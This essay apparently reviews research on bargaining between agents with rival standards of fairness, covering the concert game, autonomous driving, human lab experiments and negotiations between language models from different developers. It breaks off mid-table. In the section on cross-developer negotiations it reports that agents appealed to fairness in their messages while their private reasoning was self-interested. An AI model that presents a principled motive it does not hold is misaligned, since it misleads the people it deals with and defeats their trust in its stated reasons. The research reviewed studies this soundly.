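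In the concert game, the utilitarian reward favours Bach and the equality reward favours Stravinsky, so learners trained on these rewards could clash over more than efficiency. The other two rewards cannot be applied until someone decides which concert counts as cooperating. That decision would settle the dispute in advance, and two companies could easily choose differently.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later let agents choose their partners in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024). They used nine types of learner and rewarded some types for antisocial behaviour. Each population of 16 had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. In every episode, each agent saw what the others had last done, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

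By the end of training, about 70% of players cooperated in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, compared with about 60% where most agents followed the rule. The rule-followers almost always cooperated. But they tended to choose aggressive partners, because the rule penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator, so they could not break it with a partner that never cooperated. Their partners exploited them, and over the whole experiment the rule-followers earned less from the game than any other type.

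Partner choice could help agents in a bargaining problem, since a utilitarian player 1 could look for partners that go to Bach. The rule-followers show that whether it helps depends on what the agents' rewards lead them to look for. These agents also learned alongside one another for 30,000 episodes, which agents from separate companies would not have done.

### Orientations on the road

Driving is one of the few practical settings where researchers have studied mismatched orientations. When two drivers reach a narrow gap together, each would rather go first, but both prefer either order to a collision or a standstill. The problem resembles Chicken and the concert game.

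Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, observe that vehicles conflict when they disagree about which leads and which follows. They introduced the Area of Conflict to measure how often this happens. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) calculates it by adding up the regions, across all pairs of altruism scores between 0 and 1, where the two vehicles conflict. The equivalent figure for the concert game, using angles, is 42%, half from rival claims and half from mutual deference.

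The latter study compares several ways of building altruism into a vehicle's decisions, including social value orientation. Its new formula, Augmented Altruism, produced the smallest Area of Conflict for a wide range of rewards. The choice of formula can therefore reduce clashes even if nobody coordinates the altruism scores. But the measure evaluates one formula at a time, so manufacturers would still need to choose the same one.

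*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) uses the weighted sum and proposes that a vehicle's best angle lies between complete selfishness and complete altruism. This makes sense for a given mix of traffic, but in the concert game the best angle depends on the partner's angle. A driver's orientation is also hard to observe. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that people vary widely and that a vehicle cannot be sure what any particular driver prefers.

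Human drivers partly avoid the problem by adjusting to the situation. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) estimated drivers' social preferences when one car turned left across another's path. When the turning driver yielded, the driver with the right of way behaved almost selfishly and the turning driver more cooperatively. Turning drivers went first mainly when they would reach the crossing point sooner. Traffic rules and timing thus gave the drivers complementary roles, which a fixed orientation would not.

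*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such roles, in which 96 people played 3,456 rounds as a pedestrian or a driver approaching the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained 50, and a collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The researchers calculated each player's orientation angle from moment to moment. In the best rounds, the two angles quickly added up to about 90°. The sum was below 90° when both players raced ahead and above it when both held back.

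This matches the arithmetic of the concert game, but it is weaker evidence about preferences than it may seem. Yang and colleagues calculated the angles from distance and speed, and speeding up lowers a player's angle. Two players who race therefore have low angles by definition, whatever their preferences.

The researchers then gave language models instructions based on what had worked for people, such as making the outcome predictable early, taking a role that complements the other player's and recognising who has the advantage. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, small networks trained to imitate them played against 24 new participants. With these instructions, the combined score was nearly four times as high as with an agent given only a description of the task and 43% higher than that of human pairs, but only 12% higher than with an agent simply told to put avoiding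 collisions first.

When each network played against a copy of itself, those without the instruction about advantage scored lower. Identical agents need some difference in their situations to determine which should go first. The researchers also trained networks directly on human play, and the one trained only on the most successful rounds did worse than those also trained on failures. They suggest that its training data lacked examples of how to recover once coordination broke down.

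## People bargaining under rival standards of fairness

People who bargain over money sometimes leave with nothing, even when a deal would have made both sides better off. Economists have studied these failures in the laboratory since the 1970s, and in several experiments two standards of fairness imply different agreements. Unlike the learning agents described earlier, the participants can see the appeal of both standards and can make concessions as they bargain.

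### Equal chances or equal money

*Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1979) reports an experiment in which pairs bargained over lottery tickets instead of cash. Each player had a personal prize, and 40% of the tickets gave a 40% chance of winning it. If the two did not agree in time, both got nothing. The players typed messages and proposals at separate terminals and did not know who their partner was.

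The tickets solve a problem in testing theories of bargaining. People differ in how much they dislike risk, so an experimenter can't usually tell what a sum of money is worth to someone. Here a player could win only the prize or nothing, so the share of tickets could serve as the payoff whatever the prize. Changing a prize then changes only the units of the payoff, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions both recommend an equal split of the tickets, however unequal the prizes.

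In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Splitting the lottery tickets equally gives both players the same chance of winning but expected winnings of about $0.63 and $1.88, whereas a 75–25 split in favor of the player with the smaller prize gives each about $0.94. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports that in the 11 pairs where both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got an average of 35 percentage points more of the tickets, short of the 50 points needed to equalize expected winnings. In the 8 pairs where each player knew only their own prize, the tickets were split almost equally.

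In the concert game, tripling player 2's payoffs moved the egalitarian recommendation in player 1's favour. Here player 2's prize was three times player 1's, and people who knew both prizes also moved in player 1's favour, but by less than the recommendation did.

Later experiments confirmed that units matter. Roth and Malouf had 92 students divide chips worth 1 cent to one player and, in some conditions, 3 cents to the other. When both players knew these values, the average agreement was about halfway between equal chips and equal money. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, also rejected invariance to rescaling as a description of how people bargain.

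The Kalai-Smorodinsky function describes actual bargaining no better. In a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen, which Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that one player could receive at most 60 cents. The function would have given that player 37.5 cents, because the cap lowers the player's best possible result. All ten pairs split the dollar equally, as did ten other pairs who bargained without the cap.

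These agreements look broadly egalitarian, but people seek equality only in units they recognise. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an experiment in which players knew the size of each other's prizes in chips but not what the other's chips were worth. They could have argued for equal expected chips, as others had for equal expected money, but they mostly split the tickets equally. So the payoffs alone did not determine which standards people took seriously. Two developers would likewise need some shared view of which numbers count.

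### How often talks failed

*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) tested which players had to know both prizes before the two standards of fairness would compete. Two players bargained over lottery tickets, one for a chance at $20 and the other for a chance at $5. Splitting the tickets equally gave them equal chances of winning, while giving 20% to the $20 player and 80% to the $5 player gave each an expected $4. The experimenters varied which players knew both prizes and whether the instructions told both players what each would know.

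Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements clustered around an equal split when the $5 player did not know the other player's prize. When the $5 player knew it, a second cluster appeared around 20 to 80. Agreements did not cluster at the utilitarian outcome in money, which would have given every ticket to the $20 player. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* list how often each kind of pair failed to agree.

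| Who knew both prizes | Announced to both | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The highest rate occurred when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and neither could be sure what the other knew. When a $5 player asked for extra tickets, the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other's prize was so small. As Roth explains, the $5 player could not tell whether this doubt was genuine or a bargaining ploy.

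In the conditions without an announcement, the $5 players who knew both prizes won better terms but failed to agree more often, so their expected payoff was no higher than that of $5 players who knew only their own prize. The $20 players got worse terms and failed to agree more often.

The comparison within the column for announced information is the most relevant to AI agents, because Stastny and colleagues assume that agents know each other's rewards. When both players knew both prizes, 17% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 14% when neither did. A second defensible standard therefore added little to the failure rate when each player knew what the other knew. The tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions failed every time in the concert game, but unlike people, they had no way to settle between their standards. In the chips experiment, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements between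 players who knew that their chips had different values fell in the range from equal chips to equal money. Only 4% of that experiment's 184 games ended in disagreement, with no significant difference between conditions.

Two other lottery games in Roth and Malouf differ in how many efficient outcomes they have. In one, one player could receive at most 60% of the tickets and the other at most 30%, and both could have their maximum at once. All 19 pairs agreed, and 17 chose that outcome even though it was unequal. In the other game, the players could share up to 90% of the tickets, with at most 40% for player 2. This left a range of efficient agreements, and 4 of 19 pairs failed to reach one. The samples are small, but the difference fits the claim that bargaining problems are harder than games with one clearly best outcome.

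Information can also do harm when there is more to divide. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, had people negotiate over several issues at once. More information raised agreement rates when the possible gains were small, but it could backfire by encouraging people to take risks and bringing out conflicting preferences about fairness. Giving two AI agents more information about each other's payoffs could likewise clear up factual misunderstandings but reveal a disagreement about fairness.

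### Expectations learned in separate groups

In a further experiment, Roth and Schoumaker came close to training people in separate runs. They suspected that knowing the prizes mattered because it changed what bargainers expected their partners to accept, so they tried to change those expectations directly. Participants played 25 lottery games with known prizes of $10 and $40. In two of the groups, the first 15 opponents were computer programs that the players believed were people. The programs taught one group to expect the person with the $10 prize to get about 80% of the tickets, and the other to expect an equal split.

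For the last ten games, participants played real people from their own group and could see how each partner had recently played. The groups' different expectations persisted and led to different payoffs. Both conventions were stable, like the separate patterns that pairs of LOLA agents settled on.

These last games were the human equivalent of self-play. The experiment did not include cross-play, in which a $10 player who expected 80% of the tickets might have met a $40 player who expected 50%. Together they would have claimed 130%. In the reverse pairing, the $10 player would have expected 50% and the $40 player 20%, which could have left 30% unclaimed. Players might have avoided both problems if they had seen their partner's record, but AI agents from separate companies may not have such a record.

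### A ten-cent difference

When people cannot talk, they often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether this still works when players prefer different outcomes. Two players each chose X or Y and were paid only if they chose the same one. When either match paid both players $5, X stood out enough for a random pair to match 64% of the time.

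The researchers then made one match pay $5 to player 1 and $5.10 to player 2, and the other match pay the reverse. The chance of a match fell to 38%, worse than if both players had tossed coins. Most players chose the option that paid their partner more, so they often failed to match, like the very altruistic agents in the previous section. When the larger payment was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more, and the chance of a match was 46% or 47%.

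A later study by Parravano and Poulsen (2015) supports the main finding. Higher stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the conspicuous label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. With unequal payoffs, coordination stayed close to the rate in the game's mixed equilibrium, as it did for LOLA agents trained in different runs.

This weakens the hope that separate developers will converge on an obvious convention whenever one exists. However, the players in the experiment had conflicting interests but no conflicting standards of fairness. The game is symmetric, so a shared coin toss would have satisfied all four welfare functions, but the players had no coin and only one round. Agents that can exchange messages or meet repeatedly should find this particular problem easier.

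### Sincere beliefs that favour one's own side

Knowing their role in a dispute can change what people consider fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews an experiment in which 94 pairs negotiated a settlement in a $100,000 injury lawsuit. Both sides read the same case materials. Before negotiating, each side privately judged what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award. Accurate predictions earned a bonus.

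When participants learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward. The evidence and the possible settlements were the same in both conditions, so the extra failures came from reading the case with a side already in mind. Although the bonus gave both sides a reason to be accurate, the plaintiffs' predictions were higher than the defendants', so both sides apparently believed what they predicted.

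This complicates the distinction between sincere and opportunistic claims. A principal can choose a welfare function in good faith and still be drawn to the one that favours its side. It might choose differently if the roles were swapped, and so look like an opportunist. The bias can be reduced. In a follow-up experiment, 35% of pairs failed to settle under the usual procedure, but only 4% did when participants first listed the weaknesses in their own case. A developer could do something similar before training, but an agent that has already been released cannot reconsider its welfare function in this way. The lawsuit also differs from normative disagreement because the two sides disagreed partly about a fact, the judge's likely award.

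Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, studied the reverse order, in which people choose a standard before learning their position. They asked 114 students to choose among three rules for dividing the proceeds of a joint investment. Each student then did a task, and the better performer in each pair contributed more to the investment. If a pair failed to reach a deal, each student got back only their own contribution.

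The rules can differ widely. In an example with contributions of 400 and 100 and proceeds of 2,000, they give these results.

| Rule | Larger contributor | Smaller contributor | Students choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Return contributions, then divide the gain equally | 1,150 | 850 | 40% |
| Division in proportion to contributions | 1,600 | 400 | 35% |

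Students played eight rounds with different partners. When both partners had chosen the same rule, they could apply it at once or negotiate. About three quarters of students chose to apply it, but one objection was enough to force a negotiation, so 48% of these pairs negotiated. The larger contributor forced all 20 negotiations in pairs that had chosen equal division, and the smaller contributor forced 42 of 43 in pairs that had chosen proportional division. Some students therefore dropped a principle they had agreed on before knowing who would benefit.

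A trained agent cannot abandon its welfare function so easily, although its principal could retrain it. Another difference is that the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions all give an equal split of the gain here. The students disagreed mainly about whether contributions should count. Principals could also face that question, and choosing among these three functions would not answer it.

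The form of the negotiation also made a large difference. On average, pairs received 95% of the proceeds when they could freely exchange messages and proposals, 91% when they could talk but then each had to submit a single demand, and 77% when they could not talk.

### Punishment and feuds

Like the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, people sometimes punish others for honest disagreement about fairness. *Normative Conflict & Feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012) studied this in a public-good experiment, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Members could punish one another, and those punished could retaliate.

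If members of a group benefit unequally, they can reasonably disagree about what each should contribute. Someone who gains little may think a small contribution fair, while someone who gains a lot may see it as free-riding. Nikiforakis and colleagues found that punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when several norms were plausible. The possibility of a feud kept contributions up, but the losses from feuding cancelled out all the gains from the extra cooperation.

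Conflict between people with rival standards of fairness is the closest human parallel to the permanent mutual punishment in the theorem by Stastny and colleagues, although people can tire of a feud or talk their way out of it. *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2012) uses a game-theoretic model to explain how cooperative motives can cause exchanges to fail.

Doing without punishment is not an obvious solution. For *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl surveyed people with no stake in the outcome, who held clear but conflicting views about fair contributions, based on efficiency, equality or equity. In the accompanying experiment, every group drifted towards contributing nothing when punishment was impossible, whereas groups that could punish settled into stable patterns of contribution that varied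 with the kind of group.

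## Language models as bargainers

Language models learn from text by people who hold all the standards of fairness described above, and later training by different developers could favour different ones. Two companies' models would lose value through normative disagreement only if their standards differed and they kept to them while bargaining. Researchers have mostly studied separately what models judge to be fair, whether they follow a standard given in a prompt, and how different models perform together.

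### What models consider fair

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* asked four models from 2024 to divide items among people who valued them differently. In one problem, three items could be divided between two people to give payoffs of (80, 40), (45, 65) or (35, 35). The first has the largest total, and the second is best for whoever gets less. The third is equal but leaves one item unused.

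When the models chose from a menu, GPT-4o picked the equal division in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never did, and Gemini usually chose the option with the largest total.

The egalitarian function would choose (45, 65), which gives both people more than (35, 35), so this only looks like a clash between egalitarian and utilitarian models.

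The models' preferences also depended on the form of the question. When they had to work out a fair division themselves, each of the four rarely produced an equal one. In a problem where 33% of people proposed the equal division, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 answers and the other models never did. The models often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, and they made mistakes when comparing values. They may have proposed so few equal divisions because they failed to find them.

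*EconEvals* (2025) includes a test designed to separate a model's preferences from its competence. The model assigns tasks to workers while balancing the company's revenue against equal pay. In other runs, it pursues only one goal at a time, which shows how well it can achieve each.

Competence may also affect the results in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), where models distributed work among recipients who produced different returns. Many models strongly favoured a higher total return over an even distribution of work. Limiting the length of their answers, and so their room to reason, strengthened this tendency.

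Newer models show more agreement, at least about which divisions count as fair. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), people and models judged divisions that met various standards. Both groups most often approved envy-free divisions, in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. They less often approved divisions that only guaranteed each person a proportional share by that person's own valuation, and approved those with weaker guarantees even less often. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free division. However, this shared ranking does not show how the models would weigh a larger total against a better result for the worst-off.

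### Measured orientations

Researchers have given language models the Slider Measure, a standard questionnaire for social value orientation, since at least 2023 (*Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*). The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports mostly prosocial results. If the models really shared a moderate orientation, many would agree in the concert game.

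The measurements are not very stable, though. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and two versions of Qwen 3.5. The questionnaire has six questions, each with nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. The orientation is the angle

arctan((average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50))

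Angles between about 22° and 57° count as prosocial. Reversing the order of the options changed several models' angles. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when it was asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

The models' average angles all lay between 8° and 37°. If these angles are read as weights on payoffs, every model would prefer Bach as player 1. But the range includes player 2's threshold of 26.6°, so a change of wording might lead two models that preferred the same outcome to prefer different ones.

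Actual play also varies between developers. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and developer predicted the rate better than model size did. Cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. A company that tests its agent against a partner's model may therefore have to repeat the test after every update.

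These differences mainly concern the temptation to defect, and the models were more alike when they had to divide something. In a demand game, each player asks for a share, and both get what they asked for only if the shares add up to no more than the whole. Models from different developers typically asked for 32% to 51%, regardless of how much they cooperated elsewhere. Nearly all pairs of demands in this range are compatible, although two models that each ask for a third leave a third unclaimed. The game is symmetric, which makes an equal split an obvious answer, so it is an easy test for models that might disagree about fairness.

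### Following a norm stated in a prompt

A company that builds on someone else's model can try to set its agent's norm through instructions. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan et al., 2025) tested this in a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer suggested how to split $10, and a responder accepted or refused. After a refusal the proposer could try again, but both got nothing if they reached no deal within five rounds. The researchers prompted each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless and ran all nine pairings on six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, for 2,700 games in total.

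The agents nearly always chose a strategy that matched their instructions. For example, greedy proposers labelled their opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games. But the resulting splits were milder than the labels. Greedy proposers settled for 60% to 64% of the money on average, although the researchers expected them to keep at least 70%.

A smaller test of newer models, with ten games per condition, found that they followed instructions inconsistently. When both agents were told to be greedy, GPT-5.2's share as proposer averaged a nearly even 47% to 48%. Claude Opus 4.8 also proposed an even split when told to be greedy, except with a selfless responder, where its share was 89% to 90%. The researchers expected selfless proposers to keep 30% or less, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes kept nothing.

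Saponara and colleagues had more success with detailed instructions. They gave each model real people's questionnaire answers and the orientation those answers indicated, then told it to act accordingly in a game where two players take turns. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever stops the game takes 75% of the pot, so each player is tempted to stop before the other does. Models given more prosocial profiles generally let the game continue longer, as more prosocial people do.

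The models' own habits persisted despite the instructions. In the version of the game that ended with nothing for either player, an agent that chose at random resembled people more closely than six of the eight instructed models did. Three models also did badly on the comprehension test, though one of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, came closest to human play in the version that ended with an equal split.

Telling a model to care about a particular kind of fairness had less effect in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. When told to care about equality, only GPT-4o produced equal divisions noticeably often, in about 17% of cases. Calculating a division that meets a standard is harder than choosing whether to stop a game, which may explain the difference. A principal should therefore test its agent in the relevant kind of negotiation before relying on an instruction in the prompt.

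### Agreement through accommodation

In the ultimatum games, conflicting instructions rarely prevented a deal. Pairs of fair agents always agreed, usually at once. The other pairings needed several rounds, but delay carried no penalty in this game. A greedy proposer and a greedy responder agreed in 93.7% of games, the third-highest rate among the nine pairings, even though they might be expected to want 70% and 60% of the money, which is more than the total available.

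One explanation is accommodation, a habit of making concessions and accepting most offers. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found this habit in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. The researchers gave the same starting positions to 216 people, the language models and Bayesian agents, programs that estimate other players' valuations from their replies. Every group contained only one kind of player.

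In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and language models up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often, while the models proposed trades that were generous to their partners, who usually accepted. Across versions, the Bayesian agents gained the most, 74% to 80% of the maximum, although their self-interested proposals often failed.

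An agent that accepts almost anything will reach deals with partners whatever their standard of fairness, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that two models share a norm. Accommodation also depends on the rules of the game. It produces a deal when one agent can accept the other's offer, but if two accommodating agents prefer different concerts and must choose at the same time, each defers to the other's preference and they end up at different concerts.

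It can also be unclear why models fail to agree. In the check on newer models, agreement fell to 30% when GPT-5.4 Nano played a selfless proposer against either a fair or a greedy responder. A fair responder might refuse an offer that is too generous, but a greedy one has no reason to, so weak reasoning is the likelier cause, at least with the greedy responder. The other three models agreed in at least 80% of games in nearly every condition.

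### When developers' models meet

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports a larger test of models from different developers, using supply-chain negotiations. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many goods to order and what to pay, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each played both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the total profit, with self-play on the diagonal.

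| | Buyer GPT-5.2 | Buyer Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Seller Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Seller Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

The models divided profits very differently in self-play. A GPT-5.2 seller kept 62% of the profit when negotiating with another copy of GPT-5.2, and a Qwen3-Max buyer got 91% when negotiating with another copy of Qwen3-Max. These shares add up to 153%, so the two models could not both get them when they negotiated with each other. They still reached a deal in all 240 games, with the seller keeping about 41% and the buyer getting 59%. All 1,440 negotiations between models from different developers ended in agreement.

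Accommodation cannot be the whole explanation, because these models averaged about three rounds in self-play and so were turning down offers. They also never accepted a loss-making contract there, whereas the weakest group of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations despite instructions to refuse. A shared preference for even splits may be part of the explanation. When the buyer's predicted share of the profit was about 13% because the seller was more patient, buyers in self-play averaged 40%. When the predicted share was 91%, they averaged 71%. All nine models in the study split the profit more evenly than theory predicted in such cases.

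The three pairings of models from different developers lost little value, achieving 95.1% to 98.7% of the possible profit when averaged over both role assignments. The result was lower when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 (91.9%) or to Gemini 3 Pro (94.0%), mainly because the contracts had poor terms. The researchers attribute this to Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller. However, Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% when it sold to a copy of itself, so the combination of models must also have mattered.

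These agents were bargaining for their own side's profit, so the table shows differences in bargaining habits, which do not necessarily come from different welfare functions. An automated classifier found agents appealing to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was self-interested, so such messages are poor evidence of an agent's norm. The differences between developers largely persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers.

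### Losses that any norm would condemn

Language models waste value in harder negotiations, often through outcomes that would not be best under any welfare function. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents bought resources from a common pool for their own projects. If they tried to buy more than the pool held, both got nothing for that round. When their goals conflicted most, this happened in 24.7% of rounds. Each model could find the best joint plan when it had all the information and worked alone, so the failures arose in the interaction.

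The models repeatedly made the mistake of splitting the resources equally when another plan had a larger total reward. The researchers built the games so that the best plan could favour either agent. Partners who met for all four rounds could therefore have had both equality and the largest total by taking turns getting the larger share. An egalitarian might still defend an equal split in a single round.

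This is also the study in which mixed pairs did better than self-play under strong conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 paired with GPT-5 Mini exceeded the supply in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. But the mixed pair found the best joint plan slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 Mini did.

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between reaching a deal and reaching a good one. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in settings such as shopping and apartment rental. Buyers and sellers negotiate a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease, without knowing how much the other side cares about each. Changing the price only moves money between them, but they can increase their combined benefit by giving each side the terms it values most.

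Agents usually reached a deal but missed many of these trades. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a scale that rewards joint gains and speed. Models that cannot find out what their partners want will lose value even if they fully agree about fairness.

Coordination is even harder without discussion. Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 did well in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas but poorly in a repeated battle of the sexes, where it failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options. It did better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The model improved without being given a new standard of fairness, which suggests that the problem was its reasoning.

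*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models could not communicate, they coordinated better if they all came from the same family, such as versions of Llama or Qwen. The mixed groups' difficulty resembles that of separately trained Hanabi agents, whose conventions clash. The results for mixed pairs in the resource game suggest that this disadvantage could disappear once models can talk.

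### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives models from different developers rival welfare functions in an asymmetric bargaining problem. Those that pair models from different developers also use models from early 2026 or before, which newer ones have since surpassed.

The asymmetric concert game would allow a direct test. Researchers could tell one developer's model to maximise the total payoff and another's to maximise the smaller gain, then check in self-play that each goes to the intended concert. They could then pair the two models under the same instruction and under different ones. If the models chose different concerts only when their instructions differed, the norms would be the likely cause. If they also did so under the same instruction, weak reasoning or clashing conventions would be more plausible.

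The researchers would need to run the game both with simultaneous choices and with offers that either side can refuse. If pairs with different instructions succeed only when one agent can accept the other's offer, they may be succeeding because one agent gives way. Repeating the game with agents told not to accept less than their welfare function recommends would show how much of the agreement depends on giving way.

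## Agents that can switch welfare functions

In the ultimatum games, language models with conflicting instructions may have reached deals mainly because one of them gave way. A developer can also deliberately build an agent to give way, and choose what it gives way to. Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent several welfare functions and letting it switch between them in response to its partner. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the failures between agents with different functions, but also gave stubborn partners an advantage.

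### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

A welfare function scores outcomes, but an agent also needs to know what to do when its partner behaves unexpectedly. Stastny and colleagues define a norm so that it covers both. In a game with two players, a norm N has six parts:

N = (C₁, C₂, t₁, t₂, P₁, P₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the sets of policies that comply with the norm, for player 1 and player 2. Each player also has a test, t₁ or t₂, which it applies to the history of play so far to decide whether to punish its partner. P₁ and P₂ are the sets of punishment policies. Player i's policy is compatible with the norm if it acts as follows after every possible history h:

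- if tᵢ(h) is false, as some policy in Cᵢ would
- if tᵢ(h) is true, as some policy in Pᵢ would

In the asymmetric concert game, the players get (4, 1) if both go to Bach and (2, 2) if both go to Stravinsky. One norm is that each player always goes to Bach, even if the other stays away. The punishment is the same as the normal behaviour, because a player who stays away already gets nothing. Another norm is the same, but with Stravinsky instead of Bach.

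A norm includes more than a welfare function. Two utilitarian agents who agree on the best outcome still follow different norms if one punishes a defection for a single round and the other does so forever.

A norm-adaptive policy can act on different norms depending on what the agent has observed. Formally, it needs a set of at least two norms and a rule, sᵢ, that selects one of them after every history. The rule must select each norm in the set after at least one history. The policy is norm-adaptive if, after every history h, it acts as some policy compatible with the selected norm, sᵢ(h), would act.

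This definition is broad enough to include an agent that goes to Bach for fifty evenings and then to Stravinsky, regardless of what its partner does. Whether an adaptive policy helps depends on its rule for switching.

### Looking for another explanation before punishing

The switching algorithm that Stastny and colleagues tested extends their tit-for-tat method. The developer supplies a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one.

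1. The agent starts with one function from its set, chosen at random or by a preference order.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set.
3. If its partner is defecting, the agent punishes it, as in the original method.

The agent checks for disagreement before defection, so it punishes only behaviour that is inconsistent with every welfare function in its set. In the earlier Coin Game example, a Cooperation coin gives red 3 points and blue 1, and a blue coin gives blue 2. Under an inequity-averse function, it can be optimal for blue to take its own coin half the time. If blue always takes its own coin, the average payoffs to red and blue are (0, 2). An impartial function values this outcome the same as (2, 0), which is worse for both players than (3, 1), so the outcome cannot be optimal under any impartial function that increases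 when players gain. A flexible red agent should therefore accept blue taking its own coin half the time but punish blue for always taking it.

However, both patterns may begin with blue taking the same coin, so red needs to watch for a while before it can tell them apart, and a cheat can profit in the meantime.

In the concert game, suppose player 1 accepts both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse function and starts with the utilitarian one. Player 2 accepts only the inequity-averse function, so it always goes to Stravinsky. If one missed evening is enough for player 1 to recognise the disagreement and draw again, with either function equally likely, the players miss each other on two evenings on average and then always meet at Stravinsky.

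If both agents are flexible and each starts with the function that favours it, they also miss two evenings on average. They are then equally likely to settle on either concert, so their expected payoffs per evening approach (3, 1.5). The random draw is essential because if each agent adopted the function its partner had just used, they would swap concerts every evening and never meet.

The results in the concert game matched this reasoning. With equal chances for each function, the agents came close to the efficient payoffs whenever their sets shared a function, and failed to coordinate only when the sets had none in common.

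Stastny and colleagues note that the chances need not be equal. An agent could favour the functions its partners are likely to use, or the functions it prefers. It has an incentive to favour its own. Suppose player 1 selects the utilitarian function 90% of the time whenever it draws, while player 2 still draws evenly. Their chance of meeting after each draw remains one half, so player 1's bias causes no extra delay, but they now settle at Bach 90% of the time. Once they settle, their expected payoffs per evening are (3.8, 1.1) instead of (3, 1.5). If player 2 responds with a 90% bias towards the inequity-averse function, the two concerts become equally likely again, but the players miss each other on an average of 5.6 evenings instead of two.

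### Announcing which functions are acceptable

Agents that can exchange messages can find an overlap without trial and error. In a protocol from the earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues, each agent announces the set of welfare functions it would accept. If the sets overlap, the agents pick one of the shared functions uniformly at random, and both use the policies trained for it. If they do not, each agent uses a default policy, which in the concert game means going to its own favourite concert.

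These are the payoffs for each pair of announcements.

| | Player 2 accepts utilitarian only | Player 2 accepts inequity-averse only | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
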